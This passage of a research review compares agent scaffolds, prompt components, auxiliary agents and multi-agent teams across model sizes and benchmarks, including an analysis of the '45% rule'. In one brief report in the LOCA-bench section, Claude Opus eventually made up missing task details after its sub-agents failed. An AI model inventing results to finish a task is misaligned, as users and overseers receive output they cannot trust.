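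Removing components one at a time misses the best set in Liu's first HotpotQA run. All five components together score 0.210. A developer would first drop memory, which raises the score to 0.254, and then planning, which raises it to 0.271. Dropping either reasoning or reflection next lowers the score to 0.22 or less, so the search stops before reaching the best set, tools alone, which scores 0.284. The difference is only 0.013, and over ten seeds the scores of tools alone and the set where the search stops can't be distinguished.

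Other work has found components that depend on each other. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that looks for ways a proposed action could be wrong and writes down the possible faults before checking them. Neither design choice was effective without the other.

The version of a component that scores best on its own may also not be the best one to use in combination with others. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Research*, built a scaffold from five modules for the simulated apps of AppWorld. One version of the module for reusable procedures completed 75.4% of the development tasks when it was the only addition, and another completed 73.7%. In the full scaffold, the second version did better, completing 84.8% against 80.7%, a difference of only two or three tasks out of 57.

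Testing a chosen subset of combinations is a compromise between testing one component at a time and testing every combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a standard design that tests four components with 8 of the 16 possible combinations. This design separates each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, but it can't fully separate the effects of different pairs from one another.

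### Additive effects and sign reversals

Liu describes the effects on HotpotQA as mainly additive, meaning that each component raises or lowers the score by about the same amount whatever else is present. The evidence is a regression that predicts the score of a combination as

score = baseline + a fixed amount for each component present

This model accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised the figure only to 93.7% and worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fitting.

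The paper also reports sign reversals, in which adding a component lowers the score of one set of components but raises the score of another, so the effects are not strictly additive. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools, but raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection.

Both findings can hold because they concern effects of very different sizes. In the published scores, the presence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, so any model with a term for tools will fit well. The fixed amounts the model assigns to the other four components explain only about two-fifths of the rest, and its typical error, about 0.025, is as large as many of the differences between component sets that include tools. The additive model therefore reliably predicts that an agent without tools will do badly, but it is much less useful for deciding whether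 to add reflection.

Some of the reversals are probably noise. In the example above, the set with all four components scored 0.254 in the single run but averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, and the harm from adding reasoning to tools shrank from 0.068 to 0.018. Liu also checked 325 cases for diminishing returns, comparing what a component added to a smaller set with what it added to a larger set containing the smaller one. The larger set gained more in 56% of cases, with a confidence interval of 43% to 66%. That interval includes the roughly 50% that noise alone would produce if every component had a fixed effect.

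There is better evidence that reflection's effect depends on what else is in the prompt. Over ten seeds, adding reflection to a prompt with tools lowered the average from 0.233 to 0.193. When the prompt had both tools and reasoning, adding reflection didn't lower the average, but the change from 0.215 to 0.220 wasn't a clear benefit.

### The same components with other models

Liu ran the HotpotQA test on four more models. The last column shows how far the best smaller set of components was ahead of the full set of five.

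| Model | Tools alone | All five | Lead of the best smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.226 | 0.161 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 0.218 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (ten seeds) | 0.233 | 0.177 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.369 | 0.372 | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.398 | under 1% |

Liu concludes that interference weakens as models become more capable. The lead shrinks with size within each family, but Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller lead than a Llama model ten times its size. Every result except the one for Llama-3.1-8B comes from a single run, and the 19% lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

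The 70B model also showed a different pattern. Tools alone did no better than all five components together, and 14 of the 15 larger sets that included tools scored higher than tools alone. Two sets tied for the best score, 0.441: tools with reflection, and tools with reflection and reasoning. For this model, the evidence favors adding one or two components to tools.

Liu's broader claim, that some smaller set matched or beat all five components in every setting, is weaker than it sounds because there are 31 smaller sets. Even if the components made no difference, one of these sets would very probably come out ahead by luck. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu tested eight sets and reports that all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. The paper also says that adding memory to one of these sets lowered its score by 5%, which is too large a drop to fit within that range.

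### Possible causes

Prompt length alone might distract a small model. To test this, Liu replaced the components with meaningless text of the same length. Two real components scored 0.198, compared with 0.031 for the matching filler, and four real components scored 0.177, compared with 0.024. Liu concludes that content, not length, causes the interference.

The control shows only that filler can't substitute for real components. It scored about the same as prompts without tools, which suggests that the filler replaced the tool block too. To test whether length lowers scores, Liu would have had to compare tools alone with tools plus filler. Length still seems an unlikely cause, because the other four blocks add fewer than 1,200 characters, or about 200 words.

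The limit of 256 tokens per step may matter more. A model that has to write a plan, list its evidence and reflect has less room for the action itself, and with only four steps it has little chance to make up for a wasted one. Liu proposes that the components crowd one another in the context but says the cause remains open. Longer runs with larger limits would be a fairer test, particularly of planning and memory. In a four-step run, everything the model has found is still in its context, so it has little need for notes.

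Wording and order also had large effects. Tools alone beat all five components combined under each of three prompt wordings, by 3%, 20% and 13%, but the ranking of the component sets changed considerably between wordings. With planning and tools, the best order of the blocks scored 62% higher than the worst, about twice the 32% lead of tools alone over all five components.

Liu's components are also instructions in the model's prompt, not separate agents. The reflection block, for example, can't stop an action as a verifier can, because it only prompts the model to think again within the same reply. The study is good evidence against adding many instructions to a small model's prompt, but weaker evidence about separate agents.

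### Combining working modules

Experiments with working tools and modules show more clearly how one component can make another redundant. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three aids: the Lean compiler, which reports errors much as a verifier would; a search tool for looking up definitions; and first drafts from a smaller specialist model. The table gives the share of translations that compiled and that a model judged to have kept the original meaning.

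| Other aids | Without the compiler | With the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 61.3% |
| Drafts | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Search | 33.0% | 62.0% |
| Drafts and search | 36.0% | 60.5% |

On average, search added 12.4 points without the compiler but only 1.2 with it. Drafts added 3.9 points without the compiler and lowered scores by 2.0 with it. The compiler's error messages already contained much of what the model would otherwise have looked up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a draft may also make the model stick with a poor first version, although a 2-point loss could be due to chance.

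Planning and verification may overlap in a similar way. In a small pilot, *VReAct* (2026) found that a planner helped stronger models only when there was no verification. It tentatively suggests that a plan mainly keeps the agent disciplined, and that checks do this more efficiently. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) reports that, on simulated science tasks, self-reflection alone did almost as well as a system with both reflection and memory.

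Components can also conflict. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gave an agent notes from its earlier attempts at a database question. The stored facts identified the table to use, but a written reflection included an instruction to begin by listing all the tables. The agent followed that instruction in four of five attempts, although the facts had made the step unnecessary. Overall, adding facts to reflection lowered pass@5 from 58.8% to 52.9%. These percentages are consistent with 10 and 9 questions out of 17, so the drop may be a single question.

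Some conflicts are ordinary software faults. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) added published techniques to a coding agent running on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and tested it on 89 command-line tasks. The agent solved 15 tasks with no additions and 17 with five modules. Adding a module that had the model review its own answers cut this to 13, and replacing that module with three others gave 12. These differences are close to noise, but a specific fault was visible in the logs. One of the three modules compressed long tool results before another module stored them for reuse, so when the agent later needed an exact line from a file, it got the summary. The other two of the three had no effect because faulty connections kept their output from reaching the agent.

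Scaffolds that have grown over time may contain many parts that a given task doesn't need. In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off each module of several existing scaffolds in turn, then removed more and more of those that seemed least useful. The full version of OpenHands, a general agent with 27 modules, answered 29.4% of a sample of GAIA questions correctly. With 24 modules removed, it answered 35.0%. Many of its modules are for software development, such as instructions for handling pull requests, and don't help with general questions. Removing the last three modules as well reduced success to 14.4%. The 35.0% is the best result from about ten versions tested on the same questions, so it probably overstates the gain from removing modules.

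By contrast, PaperQA2, a scaffold that answers questions from scientific papers, did best with every module in place. Removing parts also didn't always save tokens. Without the tool for submitting its answer, the agent kept searching and answering until it ran out of steps.

A full set of components can also beat any one of them. In Yang, Lai and colleagues' AppWorld scaffold, Qwen3.5-27B completed 67.8% of the development tasks without the new modules, between 72.5% and 81.3% with one of them, and 84.8% with all five. The combined gain of 17 points was smaller than the sum of the five separate gains, about 41 points, partly because completion can't exceed 100%. Yang, Lai and colleagues had tested whole combinations before choosing one, and their method could leave out any module that didn't help. On 168 new tasks, the chosen scaffold raised completion from 69.0% to 81.4%.

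## How the value of auxiliary agents changes with model size

In Liu's tests, using all five components cost Llama-3.1-70B less than it cost the 8B version. Larger models may therefore tolerate extra components better, but that doesn't mean they benefit more from them. There are four main explanations of how the benefit depends on the model, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
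|---|---|
| Small models forget rules and lose track, so help has more to fix | Gains fall steadily as models improve |
| Small models have less room for added text and follow plans poorly | Gains rise as models improve |
| Strong models already plan and check in their own reasoning | Strong models gain little, even on tasks they often fail |
| Below a certain capability, a model can't use help at all | Gains stay near zero up to that point and then appear |

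More than one can be true. If small models need help most but use it worst, models in the middle should gain most.

### Size, capability and units of measurement

Parameter count predicts capability poorly across model families. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* that Qwen3-235B solved 20.7% of software repair tasks unaided, while GPT-OSS-120B, about half its size, solved 26.2%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tool-use tasks in *AgentFloor*, and the best of them matched GPT-5 overall. Model size alone didn't explain which models failed, and remedies that worked for one model often didn't work for another.

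Model family also matters, as Starace found on GAIA, and even two versions of one model can respond differently. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested compliance with banking rules, the choice among five scaffolds had a significant effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.003) but not on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92). A test for differences across all four of the study's models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

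The unit of measurement can also create or hide a trend. *PACE* (2026) points out that gains in percentage points shrink near 100% because little room is left to improve, and recommends comparing odds instead. A rise from 90% to 95% is half as large in points as a rise from 50% to 60%, but it multiplies the odds of success by 2.1 rather than 1.5.

The apparent effect of model size also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files, using four models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lead of their own scaffold, Mingbird, over its strongest rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest. Over the same range, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The first trend could support the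 claim that scaffolds matter less for larger models, and the second could support the opposite. Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't settle the question.

### A scaffold for desktop tasks

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of tasks on a simulated desktop computer, where agents click, type and switch between programs. The tasks have six levels of difficulty, averaging about 5 actions at level 1 and 45 at level 6. Each model attempted 50 tasks per level. Most tests ran the model in a simple loop with no other scaffold. Xie and colleagues then added Agent S3, a scaffold that plans, reasons about tools and checks intermediate steps.

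With S3, success at level 1 roughly doubled for the two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had completed nothing above level 3 by itself, but with S3 it completed 14% of tasks at level 4 and 10% at level 6. Agent S2.5, a related scaffold with a simpler self-check, produced similar gains, so S3's more elaborate checking may have added little.

This supports the idea that weaker models have many problems a scaffold can fix. It is less useful for comparing them with stronger models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the highest success rates with S3 (62% at level 1 for GPT-5.1), but Xie and colleagues don't discuss how much the scaffold contributed.

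*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) has a similar gap. Its AI-built scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 27.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 48.8%. With the best scaffold, the small model outperformed the full GPT-5.4 on all four. But GPT-5.4 ran without a scaffold, and it might have gained as much from one.

### Tools or extra agents?

Adding auxiliary agents often means adding tools at the same time. A University of Amsterdam study, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), separated their effects by giving Qwen3 models web search, Python and a file reader in two ways. In the direct version, one model called the tools itself. In the other, it acted as an orchestrator and passed each job to a sub-agent with its own tool. The study also switched explicit reasoning, or thinking, on or off in each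 part of the system.

The table gives accuracy on 165 GAIA questions. In the last column, only the main model used explicit thinking.

| Model and tools | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct tools | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tools through sub-agents | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no tools | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct tools | 20.6% | 23.0% |

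Most of the improvement came from tools and thinking. Without thinking, the 8B model answered 17 more questions when it had direct tools, but four fewer when those tools were moved to sub-agents. With thinking, direct tools added 22 questions, and moving them to sub-agents added two more. Tools helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one, adding 19 questions with or without thinking.

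The study's ICLR 2026 abstract says that small multi-agent systems "consistently outperform" much larger single agents, even ones with tools. The longer paper says only that they can outperform them. On GAIA, the 8B system with sub-agents and the 32B single agent each answered 38 questions correctly. The 8B model with direct tools and no sub-agents answered 36, only two fewer.

The difference was larger on 60 competition mathematics problems, where the 8B model with thinking solved 40% using direct tools and 55% in the sub-agent version. But the orchestrator made no tool calls on these problems, so the sub-agents were not used. The sub-agent version also includes a structured memory, which gives the orchestrator a short record of the question, its plan and its progress. Without that memory, the score fell to 36.7%.

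When the orchestrator used thinking, the size of the sub-agents made almost no difference. On GAIA, the 8B orchestrator scored 23.0% with 1.7B sub-agents and 23.6% with 32B ones. Without thinking, it scored 7.9% and 13.3%. One question asked what a character says in an online video. The orchestrator found the line with a single web search when it used thinking, but without thinking it called a nonexistent video tool 15 times until it ran out of turns.

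A model's own reasoning can therefore do some of a planner's work. The extra agents lowered the number of correct answers by four with thinking off and raised it by two with thinking on. If reasoning made the agents redundant, they should have helped less with thinking on, but the change is too small to show whether it does.

### Is there a floor?

Lin and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether weak models can use help. An agent worked through a series of tasks while another model read its trajectories and wrote advice for later tasks. The advice was mainly skills, which are written procedures the agent can load when needed. The agent's weights never changed. The table shows results on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using the best of three advice-writing models for each agent. The last column converts the published percentages into odds.

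| Agent | Solved before | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling capability benefit most and weak models benefit least. The gains in percentage points roughly fit this conclusion. In odds, however, Qwen3-32B improved about as much as the other two open-weight models, so weak models no longer appear to benefit less. Strong models gain less by either measure, but all three are Claude models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from that of model family.

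The way the agents used the skills is better evidence for a floor. On SkillsBench, a benchmark built around such procedures, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with about 96% for Opus. In one case, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, where the system didn't recognize it. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the instructions only 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus, according to a model that judged the trajectories. It also drifted further from the instructions as it worked. After loading a procedure for turning an essay into an audiobook, it treated the text as a finished script and gave up when the first attempt failed, although the procedure listed alternatives.

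Even so, Qwen3-32B's success on SkillsBench rose by 5.8 points, as much as Opus's. Qwen3-235B, which loaded skills as often as Opus, gained only 1.1 points. Failing to load and follow instructions clearly limits a weak model, but these measures didn't predict which models would gain most.

Many auxiliary agents are also less affected when the base agent fails to load skills. For example, the base agent doesn't have to load IRMA's checklist, but it still has to follow the checklist, and a small model may stop following it after a few steps.

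In customer service, an agent below the floor would never get far enough for a check on its actions to matter. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) found something close to this. Small models made about a tenth as many changes to the records as larger ones, so a scaffold had few changes to make compliant. DeepSeek-Pro, the strongest model, gained the most from written skills, contrary to the paper's prediction that gains would shrink with capability. Yang and Shi also cite Li and colleagues (2026), who report a floor below which small models fail to collaborate.

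### Help that a small model doesn't have to read

Some auxiliary modules that act on the agent without giving it more instructions can help models far too small to benefit from plans. Wang and Huang's smallest model, Qwen3.5 with 0.75 billion parameters, often repeated a failed command. In one attempt with a minimal scaffold called pi, it issued 274 requests for a directory listing, 273 of them identical. Each error message lengthened the context until it was full. The same model completed most of the task in Mingbird, which provides a dedicated tool for listing directories, blocks repeated calls and clears much of the context when the agent gets stuck.

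Wang and Huang then switched off only the rule that blocks repeated calls. The average score across the 18 tasks fell by 0.41. On eight tasks, the agent produced a required file only with the rule on, and the reverse never happened. They ran each task once per version, and a rerun can change a task's score by almost as much as the average difference, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

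A verifier had a much smaller effect. Before accepting the agent's claim to have finished, Mingbird runs six checks, such as whether the required files exist. Removing all six lowered the average by 0.08 for the smallest model and 0.12 for the 1.9B model, but neither difference was statistically clear. Removing them had almost no effect on the two larger models. An agent stuck in a loop never reaches the checks, and an agent that fails one still has to know how to fix the problem.

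These results weaken the case for a single minimum model size. The 0.75B model was too weak to recover from a simple error, but a few lines of ordinary code could interrupt the error. Mingbird's overall advantage should be interpreted with some caution because Wang and Huang designed it for small models, while most of its rivals were designed for much larger ones. The test of the blocking rule avoids this problem by comparing Mingbird with and without the rule.

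### When a richer framework makes a strong model worse

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a university website and emails, and gave them more material to search while keeping the task the same. Each model attempted 75 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material but only 34% with 128,000.

At 128,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues also ran Opus in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which can summarize the context and send jobs to sub-agents. Its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%, even though it had plenty of room to improve. The trajectories suggest why. On some tasks, Opus started many sub-agents to collect quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools to do so. It then had to restart the work itself with much of its context already full, and eventually made up some of the missing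 details.

Opus used the new features badly, which is a different problem from a planner repeating what the model has already worked out, and one usually attributed to small models. Programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls several tools and returns only the final result, helped Opus considerably. Zeng and colleagues' version raised success to 40.0%, and Anthropic's raised it to 49.3%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's version resembles the setting in which the company trained the model, though Anthropic hasn't published the details.

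Training may therefore explain some effects that seem to come from capability. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that a team of agents helped the weaker Llama 4 Maverick, but cautions that a hierarchy may add only overhead for a model trained to handle long tasks as a single agent.

LOCA-bench also compared smaller additions across models:

| Model | No addition | Reports of remaining context | Memory tool | Programmatic tool calling |
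|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 10.7% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

DeepSeek did worse with two of the three additions, while the other two models did better with all three. But DeepSeek beat Gemini on tasks with up to 64,000 tokens of material, so it wasn't generally weaker. Its context window was much smaller, at 130,000 tokens against about a million, so extra text and tool calls left less room for the task. Programmatic tool calling, which keeps intermediate results out of the context, more than doubled DeepSeek's success rate.

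### Current models and harder tasks

Late-2026 results give some support to the idea that weaker models gain more. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested models on long-context questions, both directly and in several agent scaffolds. With its best scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, GLM-5.3 from 9.5% to 42.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. GLM-5.3 still gained more than GPT-5.6-sol when measured by odds, which accounts for GPT-5.6-sol starting closer to the maximum. GLM-5.3's odds rose about sevenfold and GPT-5.6-sol's 1.4-fold. But Gemini 3.8 Flash started at 10%, almost level with GLM-5.3, and reached only 25%.

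GPT-5.6-sol was still sensitive to its scaffold, but its average gain was modest because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. The best scaffold for it, mini-swe-agent, raised accuracy on one task from 44% to 100% and lowered it on another from 58% to 42%. Another scaffold, OpenCode, lowered one of its scores from 44% to zero.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models from each of two families, Qwen and DeepSeek, which makes it easier to separate the effect of capability from that of model family. They compared the simple mini-swe-agent with OpenCode, a much fuller scaffold. On 300 software repair tasks, OpenCode solved about 18 more than mini-swe-agent with Qwen3-Max (6 percentage points), but only about 8 more with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max (2.7 points). Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained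 most, and the strongest gained less than a percentage point.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents write whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the full set of 200 tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that software repairs follow a familiar routine, which recent models may have practiced in training, while writing a whole program leaves more for the scaffold to organize.

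They also tested separate components with these two strong models. Sub-agents designed for the task added 5.9 and 4.5 points. These sub-agents studied the reference program, compared its behavior with that of the new program, and reviewed the result. General sub-agents for jobs such as architecture and code generation lowered both scores, and explicit planning produced only small gains. The gains from the task-specific sub-agents suggest that even strong models don't already do everything an auxiliary agent can do.

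### Which explanations fit best

The explanation that weaker models have more to fix has the broadest support, but it works best for familiar tasks that a model can almost do. It accounts for the gains in AgentSynth and the narrowing gap on software repairs. It can't explain why only the strongest models benefited from a fuller scaffold on ProgramBench, where all the models had plenty left to fix.

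A better explanation for that reversal is that models have difficulty using the help they are given. Lin and colleagues observed this directly when agents ignored the skills they had loaded. The explanation applies to any model given instructions or features it hasn't learned to use, as with Opus and its sub-agents. It applies much less to tools that shorten the context, and hardly at all to code that blocks a repeated call.

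The view that strong models already do the auxiliary agent's work has narrower support. Gai and Block (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained models to imitate the records of a scaffold built around a model of the same kind. The trained models did significantly worse than the scaffold. Their theory predicts that a larger model, an easier task or longer reasoning should close the gap, and their experimental results matched the prediction. A strong model can thus make a planner redundant on tasks that its own reasoning can handle, but it may still need help on harder ones.

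Small models sometimes fail too early for a verifier or a written procedure to matter, so particular combinations of model, task and help have a floor below which the help makes no difference. No study here establishes a general floor at a certain number of parameters. Other researchers have proposed a 45% threshold above which extra agents are no longer worthwhile, which is a separate claim.

How a model fails is a better guide to which auxiliary agent it needs than its size. A model that repeats a failed call needs something to interrupt it, while one that forgets a rule may benefit from a reminder if it can follow one. Adding a planner to either because it is small could lengthen its context without fixing the fault.

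## The 45 per cent rule and its test in customer service

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) derived the 45% rule from experiments with teams of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The rule predicts that adding agents should help when a single agent completes the task less than about 45% of the time, and should hurt when it succeeds more often than that. It does not take into account the model's size or the way it fails. Yang and Shi later tested the rule in customer service.

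Teams and auxiliary agents both spend extra model calls on planning and checking, so evidence about one has some bearing on the other.

### Five ways of organizing agents

Kim and colleagues, who worked at Google and MIT, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They kept the tools and task prompts the same and compared five architectures:

- **Single agent:** one model does everything in one context.
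- **Independent:** three agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents and combines their results.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate over several rounds until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table gives success rates averaged over the models, with benchmarks ordered by the single agent's score.

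| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
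| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |

Kim and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the single agent's score. The largest gain, 80.8% for the centralized team on Finance-Agent, is a rise of 28 percentage points. The largest loss, 70.0% for the independent team on PlanCraft, is a drop of 40 points. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

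The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. In a financial analysis, one agent can read news about regulation while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effects on operations. Crafting a wall in PlanCraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item, in that order. The centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did work the task required.

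A single agent did almost equally well on Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet the best team gained 28 points on one and less than 1 point on the other. The baseline success rate therefore can't be the main reason for the difference.

### Where the 45% comes from

The rule comes from a regression that predicts the success rate of each of the 260 combinations. Two of its 19 terms produce the threshold. One is the effect of the number of agents, and the other is the interaction between that number and the single agent's success rate:

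0.040 × a − 0.236 × a × p = a × (0.040 − 0.236 × p)

Here a stands for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and p for the single agent's success rate. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. If p is low, the part in brackets is positive, so more agents raise the predicted success rate. If p is high, more agents lower it. The two effects cancel at

p = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

or 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. Their single agents averaged 46.6% overall, so a point above the average should probably be slightly higher than 45%.

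The threshold is also very uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the number of agents might have no effect at an average baseline. Varying only this estimate across its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The calculation also omits other terms that change when a developer adds agents, such as coordination overhead and duplicated work.

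The interaction term is uncertain too. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results count as independent, but results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the p-value rose to 0.105.

They nevertheless call capability saturation, the shrinking benefit of extra agents as the baseline rises, their most robust finding. They point to the term for the single agent's success rate, which remains significant after the adjustment (p = 0.004). But this term shows only that all the architectures do better on tasks that a single agent does well. Another term that remains significant (p = 0.030) supports the finding better, because it suggests that architectures in which errors spread more easily fall further behind as the baseline rises.

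### How well the rule predicts

Kim and colleagues checked the rule with eight models on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of the 16 cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent solved 65% of the tasks and the decentralized team 70%.

In the published scores, the best team won in all nine cases with a baseline below 45%. Counting only the best team favours the teams, because a developer has to choose an architecture before seeing the results. The centralized team won five of the nine cases, tied two and lost two. Each score rests on only 20 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points in each direction.

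Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size. The rule reached 15 correct predictions in 4% of simulations in which the benefit of a team declined with capability, and in 1% of those in which it didn't. By that calculation, the 15 successes are some, but not strong, evidence for a decline.

Kim and colleagues included the two benchmarks in the check among the six they used to fit their final regression. However, they had already announced a threshold of about 45% when they had only four benchmarks and 180 combinations. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reported an R² of 0.513 for that earlier regression, so it explained about half of the variation in success rates.

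With six benchmarks, the regression's cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the remaining terms, including the interaction behind the threshold, improve the predictions little.

The full regression does better at ranking architectures. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out results, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly chose the hybrid team for all three, when a centralized or decentralized team did best.

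The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Kim and colleagues note that they didn't tune their prompts for each model and that six benchmarks can't represent every kind of task.

One of them, Xin Liu, added an exception in VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*. Liu expects teams to keep helping with work that divides naturally, however capable the model is. The Finance-Agent results support this. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents, just above the 45% threshold, and 79% in centralized teams.

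### A team that serves one customer

None of the six benchmarks includes a customer who reveals the task one message at a time. Yang and Shi tested whether the rule holds in such conversations, using the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. They set out their hypotheses and planned analysis before the experiment and published a log of later changes.

They compared a plain single agent with a centralized team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy advisor, all running on the same model. In the case of the customer with the office chair, the team would work like this:

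1. The customer asks to exchange the chair. The orchestrator makes a planning call, in which it updates its notes on the task and drafts its next move. This can be a message to the customer, an order to look something up or an order to change a record.
2. If the orchestrator has a question about the rules, the policy advisor answers it in a fresh context and quotes the relevant lines. The orchestrator then makes a second call to settle its next move.
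3. For a lookup, the database agent can call up to four tools before it has to report back.
4. The orchestrator reads the report and plans again.
5. For a change, such as the exchange itself, the database agent makes one call. A program records whether that call matches the order.
6. The turn ends when the orchestrator writes to the customer.

Every action that uses a tool therefore takes at least two model calls, while the single agent needs one.

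A fair comparison requires a limit on this extra work. Kim and colleagues limited total iterations, which *PACE* classes as approximate matching. Their centralized team still averaged 27.7 turns, against 7.2 for the single agent. Yang and Shi instead kept a token ledger, a running count of the completion tokens that all three agents wrote in a conversation. They didn't limit the tokens the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalized the team for reading the same prompts several times.

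The single agent first ran without a limit, which set the team's budget:

team's budget = 4 × the 75th percentile of the single agent's completion tokens per conversation

For Gemini 3 Flash in retail, the 75th percentile was 4,161 tokens, and the budget was four times that, or 16,644. All three agents shared this budget. When it ran low, they received a notice to finish and could no longer use tools. The program ended the conversation when fewer tokens remained than the single agent wrote in a typical call. Four times the 75th percentile was enough for all of the single agent's conversations.

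### What happened under the budget

Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations, including follow-up tests, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer in most of them. They used six small or inexpensive models. Each system attempted 50 tasks per domain, three times each. Of the 16 combinations of model and domain that they ran as planned, 13 passed checks for technical faults such as truncated calls. The table gives average success for those 13, first for the single agent and then for the team.

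| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7%, 45.3% | 68.0%, 44.7% | 32.7%, 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7%, 58.0% | 76.0%, 48.0% | 77.3%, 66.0% |
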